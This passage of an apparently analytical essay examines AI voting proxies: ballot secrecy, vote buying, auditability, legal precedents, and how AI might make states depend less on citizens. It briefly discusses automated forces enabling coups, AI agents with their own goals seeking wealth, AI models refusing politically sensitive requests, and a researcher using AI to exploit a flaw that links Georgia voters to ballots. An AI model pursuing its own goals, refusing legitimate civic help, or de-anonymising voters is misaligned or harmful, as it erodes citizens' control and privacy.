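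There is some evidence that being expected to vote makes people learn. In Victoria Shineman's field experiment in California, people offered money to vote did better than a control group on a later test of political information, although the payment did not depend on their scores. But the Quebec experiment found little or no such gain, and Chapman describes the research as a whole as mixed.

Full turnout by proxy would also give losing candidates a new way to claim a silent majority. They could no longer say that their voters had stayed at home, but they could say that software had cast those people's votes wrongly. *What happens when voters cede their ballots to AI agents?*, by the law professor Kevin Frazier, describes a hypothetical American state that offers every voter a "CivicU", an artificial clone built from their social media, tax returns and streaming accounts. Turnout reaches nearly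 90%, and the clones cast about a third of the votes. Out of every 100 eligible people, then, about 60 voted themselves and clones voted for about 30. If the result was 46 to 44, the loser would only have to persuade his supporters that the clones had wrongly given his opponent two of those 30 votes.

Turnout may also be worth little in itself. In *Is Compulsory Voting More Democratic?*, published on the Blog of the APA, Chiara Destri, a political theorist at the University of Milan, argues that marking a ballot counts as voting only if there is more than one real option, the mark expresses the voter's choice, and the choice helps to decide the outcome. For the vote to have democratic value, it must also be free and "reason-responsive", meaning based on the voter's own interests, values or judgement. Someone who goes to the polls only because the law requires it may spoil her ballot or tick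 a box at random. Destri expects this most among people with less education, so compulsory voting could increase the influence of the well informed.

Proxies would solve that problem, because they don't tick boxes at random. A proxy that has interviewed its owner might respond to her reasons better than she would in a hurry, but only to the reasons she gave in the interview. Its vote expresses her choice if she approved it or wrote instructions that plainly cover it. If the state enrolled her by default, the vote doesn't express her choice, even if the software guessed correctly. An owner who approves everything without reading it comes close to what Destri calls blind obedience.

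Default enrolment would also go further than the compulsory voting Chapman supports. She wants the law to require people to turn up but would leave them free to cast a blank ballot, because a state could enforce a valid vote only by ending ballot secrecy. A proxy that always votes would take away that freedom, and a proxy told to abstain would leave a record of the abstention.

Equal turnout need not mean equal votes, either. Suppose a free proxy votes as its owner would 80% of the time, and a subscription proxy does so 95% of the time. Among 100 supporters of the mayor with the free version, 80 votes go to her and 20 to her opponent, a net gain of 60. With the subscription version, the net gain is 90. Each citizen still has one vote, but on average a subscriber's vote adds 50% more to their side's margin. Polling stations give everyone the same ballot paper, and a public scheme would have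 to give everyone an equally accurate proxy, including people whose preferences current models predict poorly, such as less educated voters.

Chapman limits her argument to national elections and large provinces, so it is a weaker objection to using AI proxies for a town's budget, where nobody expects universal participation.

### Why the ballot is secret

A secret ballot protects people by letting them lie about how they voted. A man who takes $50 to vote for the mayor can vote against her and keep the money. If only one seller in five keeps his word, the buyer pays $250 for each vote gained and can't find out which sellers lied. The same uncertainty protects an employee whose boss has told the staff how to vote.

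A proxy's log would remove the uncertainty, because the seller could open the app and show the buyer his vote. The price would fall to $50, and she would pay only for proven votes. With standing authority, one payment could cover many votes. If the seller sets his proxy to follow her party and leaves it there for the roughly 300 laws that Congress passes in two years, each vote costs her about 17 cents.

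Proxies also make coercion easier. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, describes an attack in which someone obtains a voter's credentials after she has registered and votes in her place. With a proxy, a husband who knows his wife's passcode could change her settings before the election without telling her.

The lawyer Andrew Tutt (2016), in *Choosing Representatives by Proxy Voting*, proposed letting Americans delegate their votes to other people or register a default vote for a party. He admits that delegation removes the secrecy that makes votes hard to buy, but thinks the added danger is small because anyone can already photograph a ballot, bribery is a crime, and it is difficult to buy enough votes to swing an election without getting caught. The first point is fair, although in many places a voter can photograph her ballot and then ask for a new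 one, so the photo doesn't prove how she voted. The last point is weaker for software proxies, because a buyer could collect thousands of logs automatically, and each arrangement would last until the seller changed it.

Designers of voting machines have worked hard to avoid creating this kind of evidence. *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (2026) proposes a machine that gives the voter a receipt with decoy votes on it, so that she can show a coercer whatever he wants to see. He might tell her to vote for A if her number is even and for B if it is odd. An AI assistant could then find decoys that fit his instruction while the machine records her real vote for C. If she fears her husband will recognise his code on her receipt, the assistant could leave out votes from the hour when he voted.

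A proxy can't easily imitate this, because its owner needs an honest log to find out whether it is voting as she would, and someone else could use the same log to check how she voted. Letting her override the proxy in private would partly solve the problem. Estonia, which has had online voting since 2005, lets people replace their online vote later, so a coercer who watches them vote once learns little. But *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot*, by the Princeton researcher Max Springer, points out that in Georgia, as in most American states, anyone can find out whether a neighbour voted. If the public list showed who had come in person, a husband could see that his wife had gone to the polling station after he had set up her proxy.

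### Records that outlast the election

Seemingly harmless records can also threaten ballot secrecy, as they have in Georgia. Voters there choose on touchscreens that print paper ballots, and scanners store an electronic record of each ballot in random order. In 2022 researchers reported a software flaw that lets someone put the records back in voting order and, with other public data, match some voters to their ballots. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia passed on election upgrades* (2026), state officials mostly dismissed the flaw as too convoluted to exploit. Springer then exploited it with the help of AI.

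Kate Brumback of the Associated Press reports in *The secret ballot has been an article of faith in US elections* (2026) that the flaw doesn't let anyone change votes, and that Georgia's officials say they have taken steps to limit the harm. Many other places with the same equipment have installed an update that fixes the flaw. Alex Halderman, one of the researchers who found it, told her it was a wake-up call because "AI can do all of the technical work for you".

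Georgia's records at least had no names on them. A proxy company would store each voter's name with her votes and, if it used interviews like those of Park and colleagues, two hours of conversation about her life and beliefs. The danger would last as long as the company kept the files, even if its owners, its managers or the government changed.

Lavi is less worried about this. She replies that banks and armies protect their secrets online, and that people now broadcast their opinions on social media and care less about political anonymity. She thinks the need for anonymity might disappear in her model, where power is spread among all citizens, because that need comes from fear of powerful antidemocratic regimes. This overlooks employers, landlords, relatives and local party bosses, who could still pressure voters. Someone who posts her opinions has also chosen what to reveal, and can still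 vote differently in private.

Fear of exposure could also make proxies less accurate. In Chen and colleagues' model, people with unusual views have to reveal the most, and they often have the most to fear from a leak. If they withhold information, their proxies will vote more like everyone else's.

Software can threaten secrecy even without a log. An employer could use it to guess his staff's votes from a handful of personal facts, as Qi and colleagues did with their survey respondents. Staff could still deny a guess, since it isn't proof, but that may not help them if the employer acts on it.

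### Watching the count

In 2005, about two million Germans voted in a parliamentary election on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap, which stored the votes only on an electronic module. Two voters challenged the use of these machines. In its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009*, the German Federal Constitutional Court ruled the machines unconstitutional because citizens must be able to reliably check the essential steps of voting and counting "without special expert knowledge".

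The Court's reasoning rules out most of the assurances that a proxy company might offer. The Court did not accept an on-screen confirmation of the vote or a printout of the totals as enough. Neither official testing nor published source code, which only specialists can evaluate, could replace citizens' own checks. The judges worried that one software error can affect every machine that runs the program, whereas falsifying a paper election takes a lot of effort and carries a high risk of discovery. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the Court that a person with a little technical knowledge could swap the memory chip in a closely related Dutch model in under five minutes.

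The Court let the election result stand, and it did not ban voting computers. A machine could print each vote on paper for the voter to check and officials to recount, or scan a ballot that she had marked by hand. The judges left open whether other technical solutions might be acceptable. But Germany made no further moves to adopt suitable machines, according to NDI's *The Constitutionality of Electronic Voting in Germany*, so the ruling effectively ended electronic voting there.

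A proxy that fills in a paper ballot for its owner to read and post could meet the German standard. Other uses would leave citizens with much less to check.

| What an ordinary citizen could check | Owner confirms a paper ballot | Proxy has standing authority | Predictions replace ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the vote is what the voter wants | The owner reads it before it counts | Only the owner, if she looks afterwards | Nobody, unless the state shows people their predictions |
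| Whether the voter is alive and eligible | As in any postal vote | Only from the register, since the proxy of a dead owner keeps voting until someone removes it | Only from the register |
| Whether the total is right | Observers watch the count | Observers can count if the software prints every vote | Nobody, since a recount means running the program again |

The first row matters most, and it is where secrecy and inspection start to conflict. The Court rejected a suggestion from the government's side that secrecy justified limits on public checking. In a paper election, the voter marks her ballot in secret, and the public can watch everything after that. Nobody needs to check the marking, because the voter did it herself. When a proxy votes on its own, the step from its owner's views to the vote most needs checking, and an observer can't check it without seeing both the views and the vote.

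An outside auditor with the owner's permission could still run the same model on the same data and see whether the same vote came out. This would show that the company had run the program it said it was running, but a biased program would pass the test every time. Cryptographers could in principle prove the program had run correctly without revealing the data, though such a proof would satisfy only people who understood it.

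Supporters of proxies might point to postal voting. Nobody can watch people fill in their ballots at home, but the Court allows this exception because it helps as many people as possible to vote. Proxies would also raise turnout. Postal voters still choose for themselves, however, and observers can watch officials count their paper ballots. The exception therefore fits a proxy that prepares a postal ballot much better than one that replaces it.

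### Who may cast a vote

Germany's Federal Electoral Act requires people to vote personally, at a polling station or by post, and bars anyone from voting as their representative. France and the United Kingdom let a voter name another person to vote for her. That person must be entitled to vote, which rules out software. Both countries also limit how many people one person can vote for. In the UK the limit is four, of whom no more than two can be ordinary voters living in the country. In France it is normally one, or two if one of them made the arrangement abroad. These limits exist to prevent arrangements like a company voting for 300,000 people.

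Human proxies are hard to check. A British proxy marks the ballot alone, so the voter who appointed him has to take his word for how he voted. She has told only one person how she wants to vote, though, and he keeps no log. Countries that allow proxy voting treat it as a help for people who can't easily vote themselves.

The United States has not adopted proxy voting for public elections. Frazier reads its Constitution as barring officials from counting any vote that a human did not explicitly cast. In his hypothetical, the state argues against this reading by citing its power to run elections, the absence of a federal ban and proxy voting in colonial America. The developers say that a citizen's clone is the citizen, so using it is more like searching online for advice than giving away a vote. Their argument is hard to accept, since the clone votes without its owner having decided anything.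 Frazier's reading seems to me better as policy than as interpretation, because he rests it on the need to protect democratic autonomy and stability and cites no clause that mentions how a voter must vote.

Tutt wrote about delegation to people, but much of his analysis also applies to AI proxies. He finds nothing in the Constitution's text against delegation and thinks legal challenges would probably fail. A delegate who holds ten votes doesn't have more than his share, because each vote still belongs to the person who gave it to him. Counting the votes of people who used to stay at home would dilute other people's votes only if those other voters had a right to have them stay at home.

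Tutt thinks the most serious challenge is the argument that votes are inalienable, meaning that voters can't transfer them to anyone else. This could be because voters hold a public trust, because they need to vote in person to make them think, or because the vote belongs to the community. Tutt answers that Americans already delegate most political decisions to representatives and can let others make life-or-death medical choices for them. He concedes that it is hard to predict how courts will treat an argument that no legal text supports.

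Tutt's case is weaker when the delegate is software. He would make delegates legally responsible for acting in the voter's interest, as a fund's trustees are, and he expects them to follow politics closely because so many people rely on them. A program can't owe a legal duty, though its maker could. His colonial precedents are also mixed, since several are towns that sent deputies to an assembly, which looks more like ordinary representation. He also notes that early Americans thought of husbands as voting for their wives, and of slaveholders as voting in some sense for the people they enslaved. Tutt infers that if the law could force such arrangements on people, they should be free to choose one. But the same history shows that a claim to vote on someone's behalf can mean very little.

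Corporate voting is a more favorable precedent for AI proxies. The common law generally prohibited shareholders from voting by proxy, but every American state now allows it. Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* describes reports that JPMorgan is replacing human advisers with an AI system to vote $7 trillion of its clients' assets. But shareholders with more shares get more votes, and nobody has promised to keep those votes secret. The precedent therefore can't show that software preserves equality or secrecy, only that large institutions will trust it with votes.

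A voter who reads and approves what her proxy has filled in has arguably cast the vote herself, so this use of proxies would raise the fewest legal problems. American law already lets people who can't see or read a ballot choose someone to help them, other than their employer or union. Legislators could apply the same rule to proxies, since an Amazon worker should probably not have her ballot filled in by a proxy that Amazon runs.

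Lawmakers have so far worried mostly about AI that deceives voters. Public Citizen's *Tracker* lists state laws and bills on deepfakes in elections, including a law Alabama enacted in 2024. The FAIR Elections Act, which Senators Jeff Merkley and Alex Padilla introduced in June 2026, would ban knowingly spreading false AI-generated content to stop people from voting, and would limit how states remove people from voter rolls, according to Biometric Update's *US senators propose curbs on AI generated election deception*. Vermont's *An act relating to artificial intelligence and elections* (2026) deals with deceptive media and labels on political advertising rather than proxies. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes somewhat closer, because it treats systems meant to influence how people vote as high-risk, though that description fits an AI adviser better than software that votes by itself.

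A more relevant bill is Arizona's *SB 1565*, which would have barred AI and learning software from any machine or device used in the state's elections. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it in 2023. It is unclear whether the ban would have covered an app on a voter's own phone. If a state introduces proxies without settling such questions, a court may have to answer them after an election, as in Frazier's hypothetical, when everyone already knows which candidate each answer would help.

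## Check what votes control when the state needs citizens less

Votes could achieve little even if every one were cast and counted properly, by proxy or by hand. Elections matter because the winners control the state and have reason to care what voters think of them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken both conditions. If they are right, much of the damage would happen even without proxies, so anyone judging a proxy scheme has to separate that damage from any the proxies add.

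### Why governments have needed their people

Kulveit and colleagues suspect that governments pay attention to citizens less because of elections than because they need citizens' taxes, work and military service. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in 1990 that this need helped push rulers into sharing power. A state that wants skilled workers also has to educate them, and educated people are harder to govern without their agreement. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments invested in schools and the rule of law, and democracy followed after about two generations.

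A government's dependence on its citizens also affects many decisions that never reach a ballot. Suppose taxes on wages supply 80 of every 100 euros a government collects. Ministers want an emergency law that is worth 3 euros to them, but they expect it to cause strikes that would cut wages by a tenth. The strikes would cost the treasury 8 euros, so the ministers drop the law. Now suppose taxes on AI companies have replaced most of this revenue, and taxes on wages supply only 10 of every 100 euros. The same strikes would cost 1 euro, so the ministers pass the law, even though voters' opinions and the voting system have not changed.

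In an interview with the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and one of the paper's authors, says that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks Canadian public health officials would have kept COVID lockdowns going longer if the economy had not needed people back at work. He also says truckers who opposed a vaccine rule could disrupt the capital for weeks because they had trucks.

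Being needed protects people only if they can withhold what the powerful want from them, by striking, refusing to pay or leaving. Slaveholders needed the people they enslaved, and the Khmer Rouge needed Cambodia's farmers but caused the deaths of roughly a fifth of the population. Voters have made withholding safer, for instance by electing governments that legalised strikes, so voting and withholding have supported each other.

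### Taxes, soldiers and laws

Enríquez and colleagues argue that if AI does most of the work, it will also generate most of the tax revenue, and governments will have less financial reason to keep people healthy and skilled. They propose a tax on tokens, the chunks of text that AI models process, and want legislators to pass it before governments stop depending on workers. But a state that relies on such a tax already depends less on workers. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if the state replaces lost wages with payments, it gains economic leverage over the people it pays.

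Duvenaud expects politics in such a country to become a contest over the size of each group's payment. People without jobs would campaign constantly, because they would have plenty of free time and no other way to raise their incomes. Governments that tolerate protest today, when most people have to go to work, might decide that it had become too risky to allow.

Police and soldiers restrain a government because they can refuse orders to attack the population they belong to. In Romania in December 1989, the army changed sides and Nicolae Ceaușescu fled the same day. Armed drones would not refuse, and good enough surveillance might let a state stop a protest before it formed. Duvenaud thinks automation would also make coups easier. Today, if someone announces on the radio that he is the new president, people can telephone soldiers they know and ask whether it is true. If a few administrators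 controlled a robot army, someone seizing power would have to persuade very few people.

Przeworski's model of peaceful removal gives an idea of how much this matters. In the earlier example, the side in office takes 70% of the benefits of government and has a 60% chance of winning the next election, and holding elections is worth 5.24 to the incumbent out of a total of 10. Suppose refusing to hold them starts a struggle that destroys a fifth of the total, leaving 8. If many soldiers would not fire on a crowd and she would win only half the time, refusing is worth 0.5 × 8 = 4, so she holds the election. If automated forces make her certain to win, refusing is worth 8, which is more than she gets from holding the election.

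| Incumbent's chance of winning the struggle | Value of refusing if the struggle destroys half the total | Value of refusing if it destroys a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 70% | 3.5 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 5.0 | 8.0 |

Changing how people vote cannot solve this problem. Even an incumbent who was certain to win every future election would get 0.7 a term for ever, which is worth only 7. So once refusing is worth 8, no voting method gives her a selfish reason to hold elections, however accurate or well audited it is.

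The table also shows that the prospect of a destructive struggle protects elections even when the incumbent would surely win. Workers can increase the damage from a coup by staying at home. If AI does their work, a coup does less damage, so automation could raise both the incumbent's chance of winning and the value of what she wins. The model leaves out conscience, courts and foreign pressure, and many incumbents have left office when they could probably have stayed. But Przeworski's point was that elections could survive even selfish rulers, and automation would remove that protection. Requiring several independent people to approve any use of automated force would do more to help voters remove rulers peacefully than any improvement to the ballot.

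Laws depend on people too. A clerk can overlook a missing form, and a judge can read a harsh statute narrowly. If AI systems draft and interpret most laws, Kulveit and colleagues fear that citizens will no longer be able to understand the laws without help from more AI. Governments would have sensible reasons for allowing this. Software costs less than officials, runs all night and does not take bribes, and a country that insisted on human officials might fall behind its rivals.

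### When people vote and nothing follows

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, life may look good. Crime falls, services improve, and elections take place on schedule. But ministers rely on AI to recommend, draft and interpret laws, and other AI systems carry out the policies. Oversight boards still meet, but they need AI to understand what they are overseeing. People keep voting for what they want, but their votes no longer determine the main decisions. In the more extreme outcome, the state treats citizens as a nuisance to manage.

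Duvenaud thinks voters would notice and be unable to do much about it. Politicians would promise to protect jobs or keep people in charge, then find after the election that slowing automation would put the country at a disadvantage. Voters would replace them with others who made the same promises. He adds that nobody ever held a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons, which is nearly true. (The Swiss voted in 1962 on whether to ban them, and decided not to.)

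Votes can also lose their effect because the state grows weak. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, use Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that free societies occupy a "narrow corridor" between a state too strong for its people and one too weak to govern them. AI that matched skilled people at most tasks could push a country out on either side. A government could use it to watch and control everyone, or private groups could use it to escape the government's reach. In the second case, voters would still choose who governed, but the winners would have less to decide.

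*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that democratic states fail to hold economic power to account even when they are working normally, so looking to them to control AI is a mistake: "if democracy is the answer, you've asked the wrong question." This overlooks the progressive income taxes, factory laws and public pensions that elected governments brought in against the wishes of much richer people. But those governments acted when factory owners needed workers and generals needed recruits, so we cannot tell from this history how much voters would have achieved with their votes alone.

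### What oil money does to governments

Some governments already depend little on taxing their people because they live largely on income from abroad, usually from selling oil. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that governments become more independent of citizens they don't need to tax, and can use the outside income to buy the loyalty of elites and the army. Duvenaud thinks Saudi Arabia is the closest existing parallel to a state that no longer needs its people's work. Saudi Arabia and Oman have both spent heavily on their citizens, and Enríquez and colleagues are wrong to write that most people there live in abject poverty. But citizens of both countries cannot vote their governments out.

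The statistical evidence is mixed. In 2001, Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports were less democratic, even outside the Middle East. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons confuse the effect of oil with other differences between countries. Weak states with little industry, for example, may be both autocratic and dependent on oil. When they followed individual countries over much longer periods, they found that greater reliance on natural resources did not make them more autocratic, and sometimes seemed to make them less so.

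Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the result depends on the period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or took a far larger share, and Andersen and Ross argue that oil did hold back democracy from that point. If they are right, the danger comes more from governments collecting the money directly than from a country having it, so it would matter a great deal who owns the AI.

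Most of this research is about whether autocracies become democracies, and less of it is about whether democracies decay when the money arrives. Norway had been a democracy for decades when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it still is one.

Brazilian towns provide closer evidence on that question, because they elect their mayors whether their money comes from local taxes or federal transfers. Federal transfers jump when a town's population passes certain thresholds, so towns just above a threshold get more money than otherwise similar towns just below it. Fernanda Brollo and colleagues reported in 2013 that the extra money led to more corruption and less educated candidates for mayor. In a 2017 study, Lucie Gadenne found that towns that became better at collecting their own taxes improved their school buildings and equipment, while extra transfers brought no such improvement.

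This suggests that elections discipline mayors less when the money comes from elsewhere, even though voters can still remove them. The evidence is a limited guide to AI, because mayors don't command armies and the transfers still come from taxpayers in other places. But it does point to a possible remedy. In 2011, Shantayanan Devarajan and colleagues proposed that oil-rich countries pay some of their revenue directly to citizens and then tax part of it back, so that people would care how the government spent the money. A government could do the same with AI revenue, although people who live on its payments have less to withhold from it than people who earn wages.

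### Whether ordinary democracy could cope

*Liberalism Forever* (2026), by Goldstein and Salib, is the most direct reply to Kulveit and colleagues. Goldstein and Salib defend markets and elections as the best institutions for a world full of advanced AI. They argue that voters do not want to starve and will demand redistribution, as they did after industrialisation, and that people who receive a large share of the wealth will still be the economy's main customers, so companies will keep making what people want. They also doubt that human work will become worthless as soon as AI can do everything better, since there may be more valuable work than AI has time for.

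They think the comparison with oil states is mistaken. Hazem Beblawi, an economist who helped develop the theory of rentier states, applied it only to governments that live on income from abroad and need very few people to collect it. A government that taxed domestic AI companies would need their owners' cooperation. If the owners refused to pay or shut down production, it would lose revenue, as it does in a strike today. This is a fair criticism of the analogy, but the power to withhold revenue protects only the owners. The government would have to keep fifty million people reasonably content if they all owned shares in the AI companies, but if five families owned everything, other citizens would have only their votes.

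Goldstein and Salib answer that votes would be enough. They rely on selectorate theory, which explains what leaders do by how many supporters they need to stay in office. If a leader has 100 million euros to spend and needs 500,001 votes out of a million, she can give each supporter just under 200 euros, so it is cheaper to win them over with hospitals that everyone can use. If she needs only 100 generals, she can give each of them a million euros. An elected leader therefore has reason to serve the public wherever her money comes from, and could tax or seize a company that five families own.

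That reasoning holds as long as the leader needs the 500,001 votes, but automated force could remove that need. Goldstein and Salib suggest that technology may also give ordinary citizens access to powerful weapons, which would make leaders more afraid of a revolt. They add that AI agents may have goals of their own and might want a share of the wealth, which would force leaders to bargain with them. Neither possibility is very reassuring. Widely available weapons would endanger everyone, and AI soldiers that might disobey out of self-interest are a poor substitute for human soldiers who would refuse to shoot their neighbours. Goldstein and Salib's case for elections is strong in countries where people still control the army.

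Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios in which people gradually lose influence treat them as onlookers. These scenarios include plenty of feedback that speeds up the loss and almost none that slows it. He expects organised resistance, like that of the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. He also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and China's government keeps tighter control of both companies and public debate. Fear of what AI will do could change its course before it has done much. He calls the point at which such expectations redirect the technology the "social singularity".

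Jedlička is probably right that no country will lose its influence quietly. But his examples also show why timing matters. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, while the writers won some protection because the studios could not do without them. People who resist while their work still matters have a much better chance than those who wait. Jedlička accepts that the gradual path could continue for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted it.

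Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the automation company Mechanize, questions whether a peaceful loss of relative power would be bad. Europe's aristocrats lost influence during the industrial revolution, but many lived well, and most other people were better off. If people's share of the economy fell from 60% to 6% while the economy grew fiftyfold, they would be five times as rich. Barnett expects laws to protect them, just as laws protect a retired person who could not defend her savings by force. He also thinks AIs may deserve moral consideration, in which case their flourishing would have value of its own.

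Part of this dispute is about values, as Duvenaud's estimates show. He puts the chance that almost everything he cares about will be gone by 2100 at 70% to 80%, but at only 5% to 10% if a thriving civilisation of competing AIs counts as a good result. How to protect human beings is a more practical question. The retired person is safe because courts, police and elected governments enforce her rights, and many of the people who run them expect to retire too. Barnett gives us reason not to treat every loss of influence as a disaster, but he assumes that someone will still enforce the law against the most powerful.

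### What proxies would add

Proxies would not cause most of these problems, and they could help with some of them.

| What could go wrong | With human ballots | What proxies would change |
|---|---|---|
| The government lives on AI revenue and has less reason to please voters | It happens anyway | Very little |
| Automated forces keep a defeated government in office | It happens anyway | Errors in the proxies give the government an extra excuse |
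| Laws become too complex to follow | Citizens vote without understanding them | A good proxy could explain them |
| People give up on voting | Turnout falls, and everyone can see it | Turnout stays high |
| Powerful groups want to control the vote | They have to persuade or cheat many people | They could alter one system |

The fourth row gives the most serious objection to proxies. People tend to stop voting when they think it makes no difference, so falling turnout is a warning. In a country where elections had lost their effect, turnout might fall from 75% to 45%, and journalists would ask why. If proxies voted for everyone who stayed at home, turnout would appear close to 100%. The government could cite that figure as proof of public support, while people who no longer needed to vote lost the habit of discussing politics.

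A government could also mislead people about how often it obeyed them. Suppose proxies decide 100 bills in a year and the government carries out 85 of the decisions. If ministers had wanted the same result on 80 of the bills anyway, the citizens got their way on only 5 of the 20 bills on which they and the ministers disagreed. Kolodny would say the citizens had a good deal of correspondence but not much influence. If ministers had to publish their position on each bill before the proxies voted, anyone could calculate this.

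More general measures are harder to design. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how complex laws have become, how far police forces and lawmakers rely on AI, and whether democratic procedures still change what governments do. Some of them are also working on an index of disempowerment. Duvenaud says this is difficult because AI that helps people make better decisions can look much like AI that takes those decisions away from them.

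Proxies could give citizens capable advocates. Kulveit and colleagues include AI delegates among their proposed remedies, provided that the delegates represent people faithfully and can keep up with institutions that move at machine speed. A proxy could read a 2,000-page bill overnight and warn its owner that one clause abolished her right to appeal against a benefits decision. If a million proxies pooled their owners' experiences, with permission, the owners could learn within hours that many others shared their complaint, much as citizens learn from an election result in Fearon's model.

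Governments may not allow AI proxies to help citizens oppose them. Duvenaud points out that nearly everyone agrees AI should refuse to help people build bombs, but a government might also want it to refuse to help organise an effective protest. He fears that officials will have AI that does whatever they ask, while everyone else gets "hobbled civilian versions". There are already signs of such restrictions. Jedlička cites research in which some Chinese models refused politically sensitive requests, in line with the country's content rules. A restricted proxy could vote faithfully on hundreds of bills and never mention that one of them would ban its owner's union. Anyone assessing a proxy should ask whether it is allowed to advise its owner to oppose the government that licenses it.

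Duvenaud would like people to run AI on machines they own, where nobody else can change its loyalties. He also worries that freely available AI could help terrorists make biological weapons, and he expects governments to use that danger to justify excessive controls. He would be delighted by a technical way to block the few most destructive uses without restricting the rest, but he does not claim that one exists.

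AI advocates could also damage relations between citizens and officials. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) considers people who have lost trust in automated decisions about public goods and welfare. They may stop dealing with the authorities, and their AI advocates could withdraw on their behalf. Officials would then keep following their procedures while the software acted on its owners' suspicions, and neither side would explain itself to the other.

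Proxies that voted on every bill would create another danger. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that direct democracy would necessarily serve people better in the long run, because it would expose the state to any influence AI-made culture has on their opinions. Duvenaud expects that as long as human votes still matter, there will be strong pressure to change people's minds or to create machines that in effect have their own votes. Proxies with standing authority would be an obvious target for both efforts.

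Software is also easy to copy. Goldstein and Salib warn that if AIs could vote in their own right, whoever bought the most computing power could buy the election. They suggest that an AI built to do one person's bidding might have no vote, since its vote would only duplicate that person's. A proxy that casts only its owner's vote avoids this problem only as long as officials can match every proxy to one living citizen.

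If predictions replaced ballots altogether, a government would also lose one of its remaining practical reasons to need its citizens. A paper election takes many thousands of people to run the polling stations, watch one another and count the votes. They know people in every town, and any of them can refuse to sign a false result. A government that wanted to ignore an election would have to overcome any resistance from them. Producing a prediction would take only the staff who run the software.

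## Choose which votes to delegate and what safeguards to require

A country could keep its ballots and the people who count them and still let software cast some of the votes. Whether that is wise depends partly on what people do after they delegate a vote. Shareholders and members of some online organisations already delegate votes, so a country can learn from them first.

### Where people already delegate

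Someone with savings in a mutual fund usually has no say in how the fund votes at company meetings, because the manager votes all the shares. Since 2021 the biggest managers have begun letting investors choose among ready-made voting policies, some based on environmental or religious principles, and the fund votes each investor's portion accordingly. In a pilot by the fund manager Vanguard, only 2% of eligible small investors picked one, as Fulay, Demir and colleagues report in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025).

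Take-up has grown since. According to Vanguard, more than 82,000 investors had chosen among five policies by July 2025. They held nearly $9 billion of the $264 billion eligible, or about 3%, and no policy attracted more than 35% of them. That October, Vanguard (2025) expected more than 10% of clients in the participating funds to take part, and Vanguard (2026) has since opened the scheme to about 22 million people. Still, most people offered the scheme have not chosen a policy, though it takes only one choice from a short menu.

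Fulay and colleagues would replace the menu with an AI representative for each investor, which would estimate the probability that she supports a proposal. The fund would add up these probabilities, weighted by how much each investor owns. Suppose three investors own 60%, 30% and 10% of a fund, and the AI estimates their chances of supporting a climate proposal at 55%, 20% and 90%. Adding the weighted probabilities gives 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.90, or 48% support. Rounding each probability to a yes or a no first gives 70%. Fulay and colleagues leave both methods open, but a public scheme would have to choose one by law before anyone knew which side it helped.

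ExxonMobil offers less choice. Since September 2025 it has invited small shareholders to let the company vote their shares as its board recommends, at every meeting until they cancel. By March 2026 more than 100,000 people, together holding over 3% of the shares, had enrolled, according to Bloomberg Government's *NYC Pension Asks Exxon to Alter ‘Self-Interested’ Voting Program* (2026). New York City's comptroller proposed adding independent options, and the proposal won 23.5% of the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Exxon Shareholders Strike Down Changes to Retail Voting Program* (2026). The enrolled shares presumably helped defeat it, since the company votes them as the board recommends.

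A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is an online group that usually runs some cryptocurrency software and whose members vote on proposals with tokens they own. Most members ignore the votes. Droll, Kaushik and Messias, in *A Value-Based Delegation Framework For Inclusive Community Representation*, cite earlier work in which only 1% of users voted frequently. Members can also delegate their tokens' voting power to another person. Hall and Miyazaki (2024), in *What Happens When Anyone Can Be Your Representative?*, studied 18 DAOs with more than 250,000 voters and found that members had delegated 17% of tokens on average, many of them to a few popular delegates.

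The closest thing so far to AI voting proxies ran in a DAO called Arbitrum. In September 2024, its members lent 7 million tokens of voting power for a year to a project called Event Horizon, which promised to bring in small holders by giving them extra votes. A critic in the forum thread *Event Horizon Updates* counted an average of 16 voters per proposal, compared with a forecast of more than 2,600. Event Horizon then switched to AI agents, which users could set up by answering questions for under two minutes. It reported that its voters rose from about 10 to 150 within two weeks.

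In *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, Sinkas asked the DAO to decide whether to approve the pool's switch to agents and to consider reducing its votes. One group of delegates asked who controlled the 187 active agents, since only 18 people had voted in December. Many others objected that they had lent the pool its tokens to bring in people, not agents. The DAO cut the pool to 100,000 tokens, which L2BEAT, which made the proposal, considered meaningful but too few to swing a vote decisively.

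Event Horizon's own pool backed the cut by 189 votes to 25. This is weak evidence that agents will vote to reduce their own power, because Event Horizon's founder had publicly supported the cut and outsiders could not tell how many of the 189 votes came from people.

Users of Event Horizon could preview a vote and override it by voting themselves. Event Horizon reported the number of agents in its update, but not the number of overrides. On the Cosmos Hub, another network, the company or person who looks after a member's tokens uses them to vote unless the member votes directly. Few members do, according to *Introduce a Validator Governance Vote Power Cap*, a 2026 proposal to change the rule. On Habermolt, 8 of 91 users, or about 9%, ever revised an opinion their agent had written. If voters corrected 9% of their proxies' mistakes, proxies that misread 15% of voters would still misrepresent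 13.7%.

### What selling up changes

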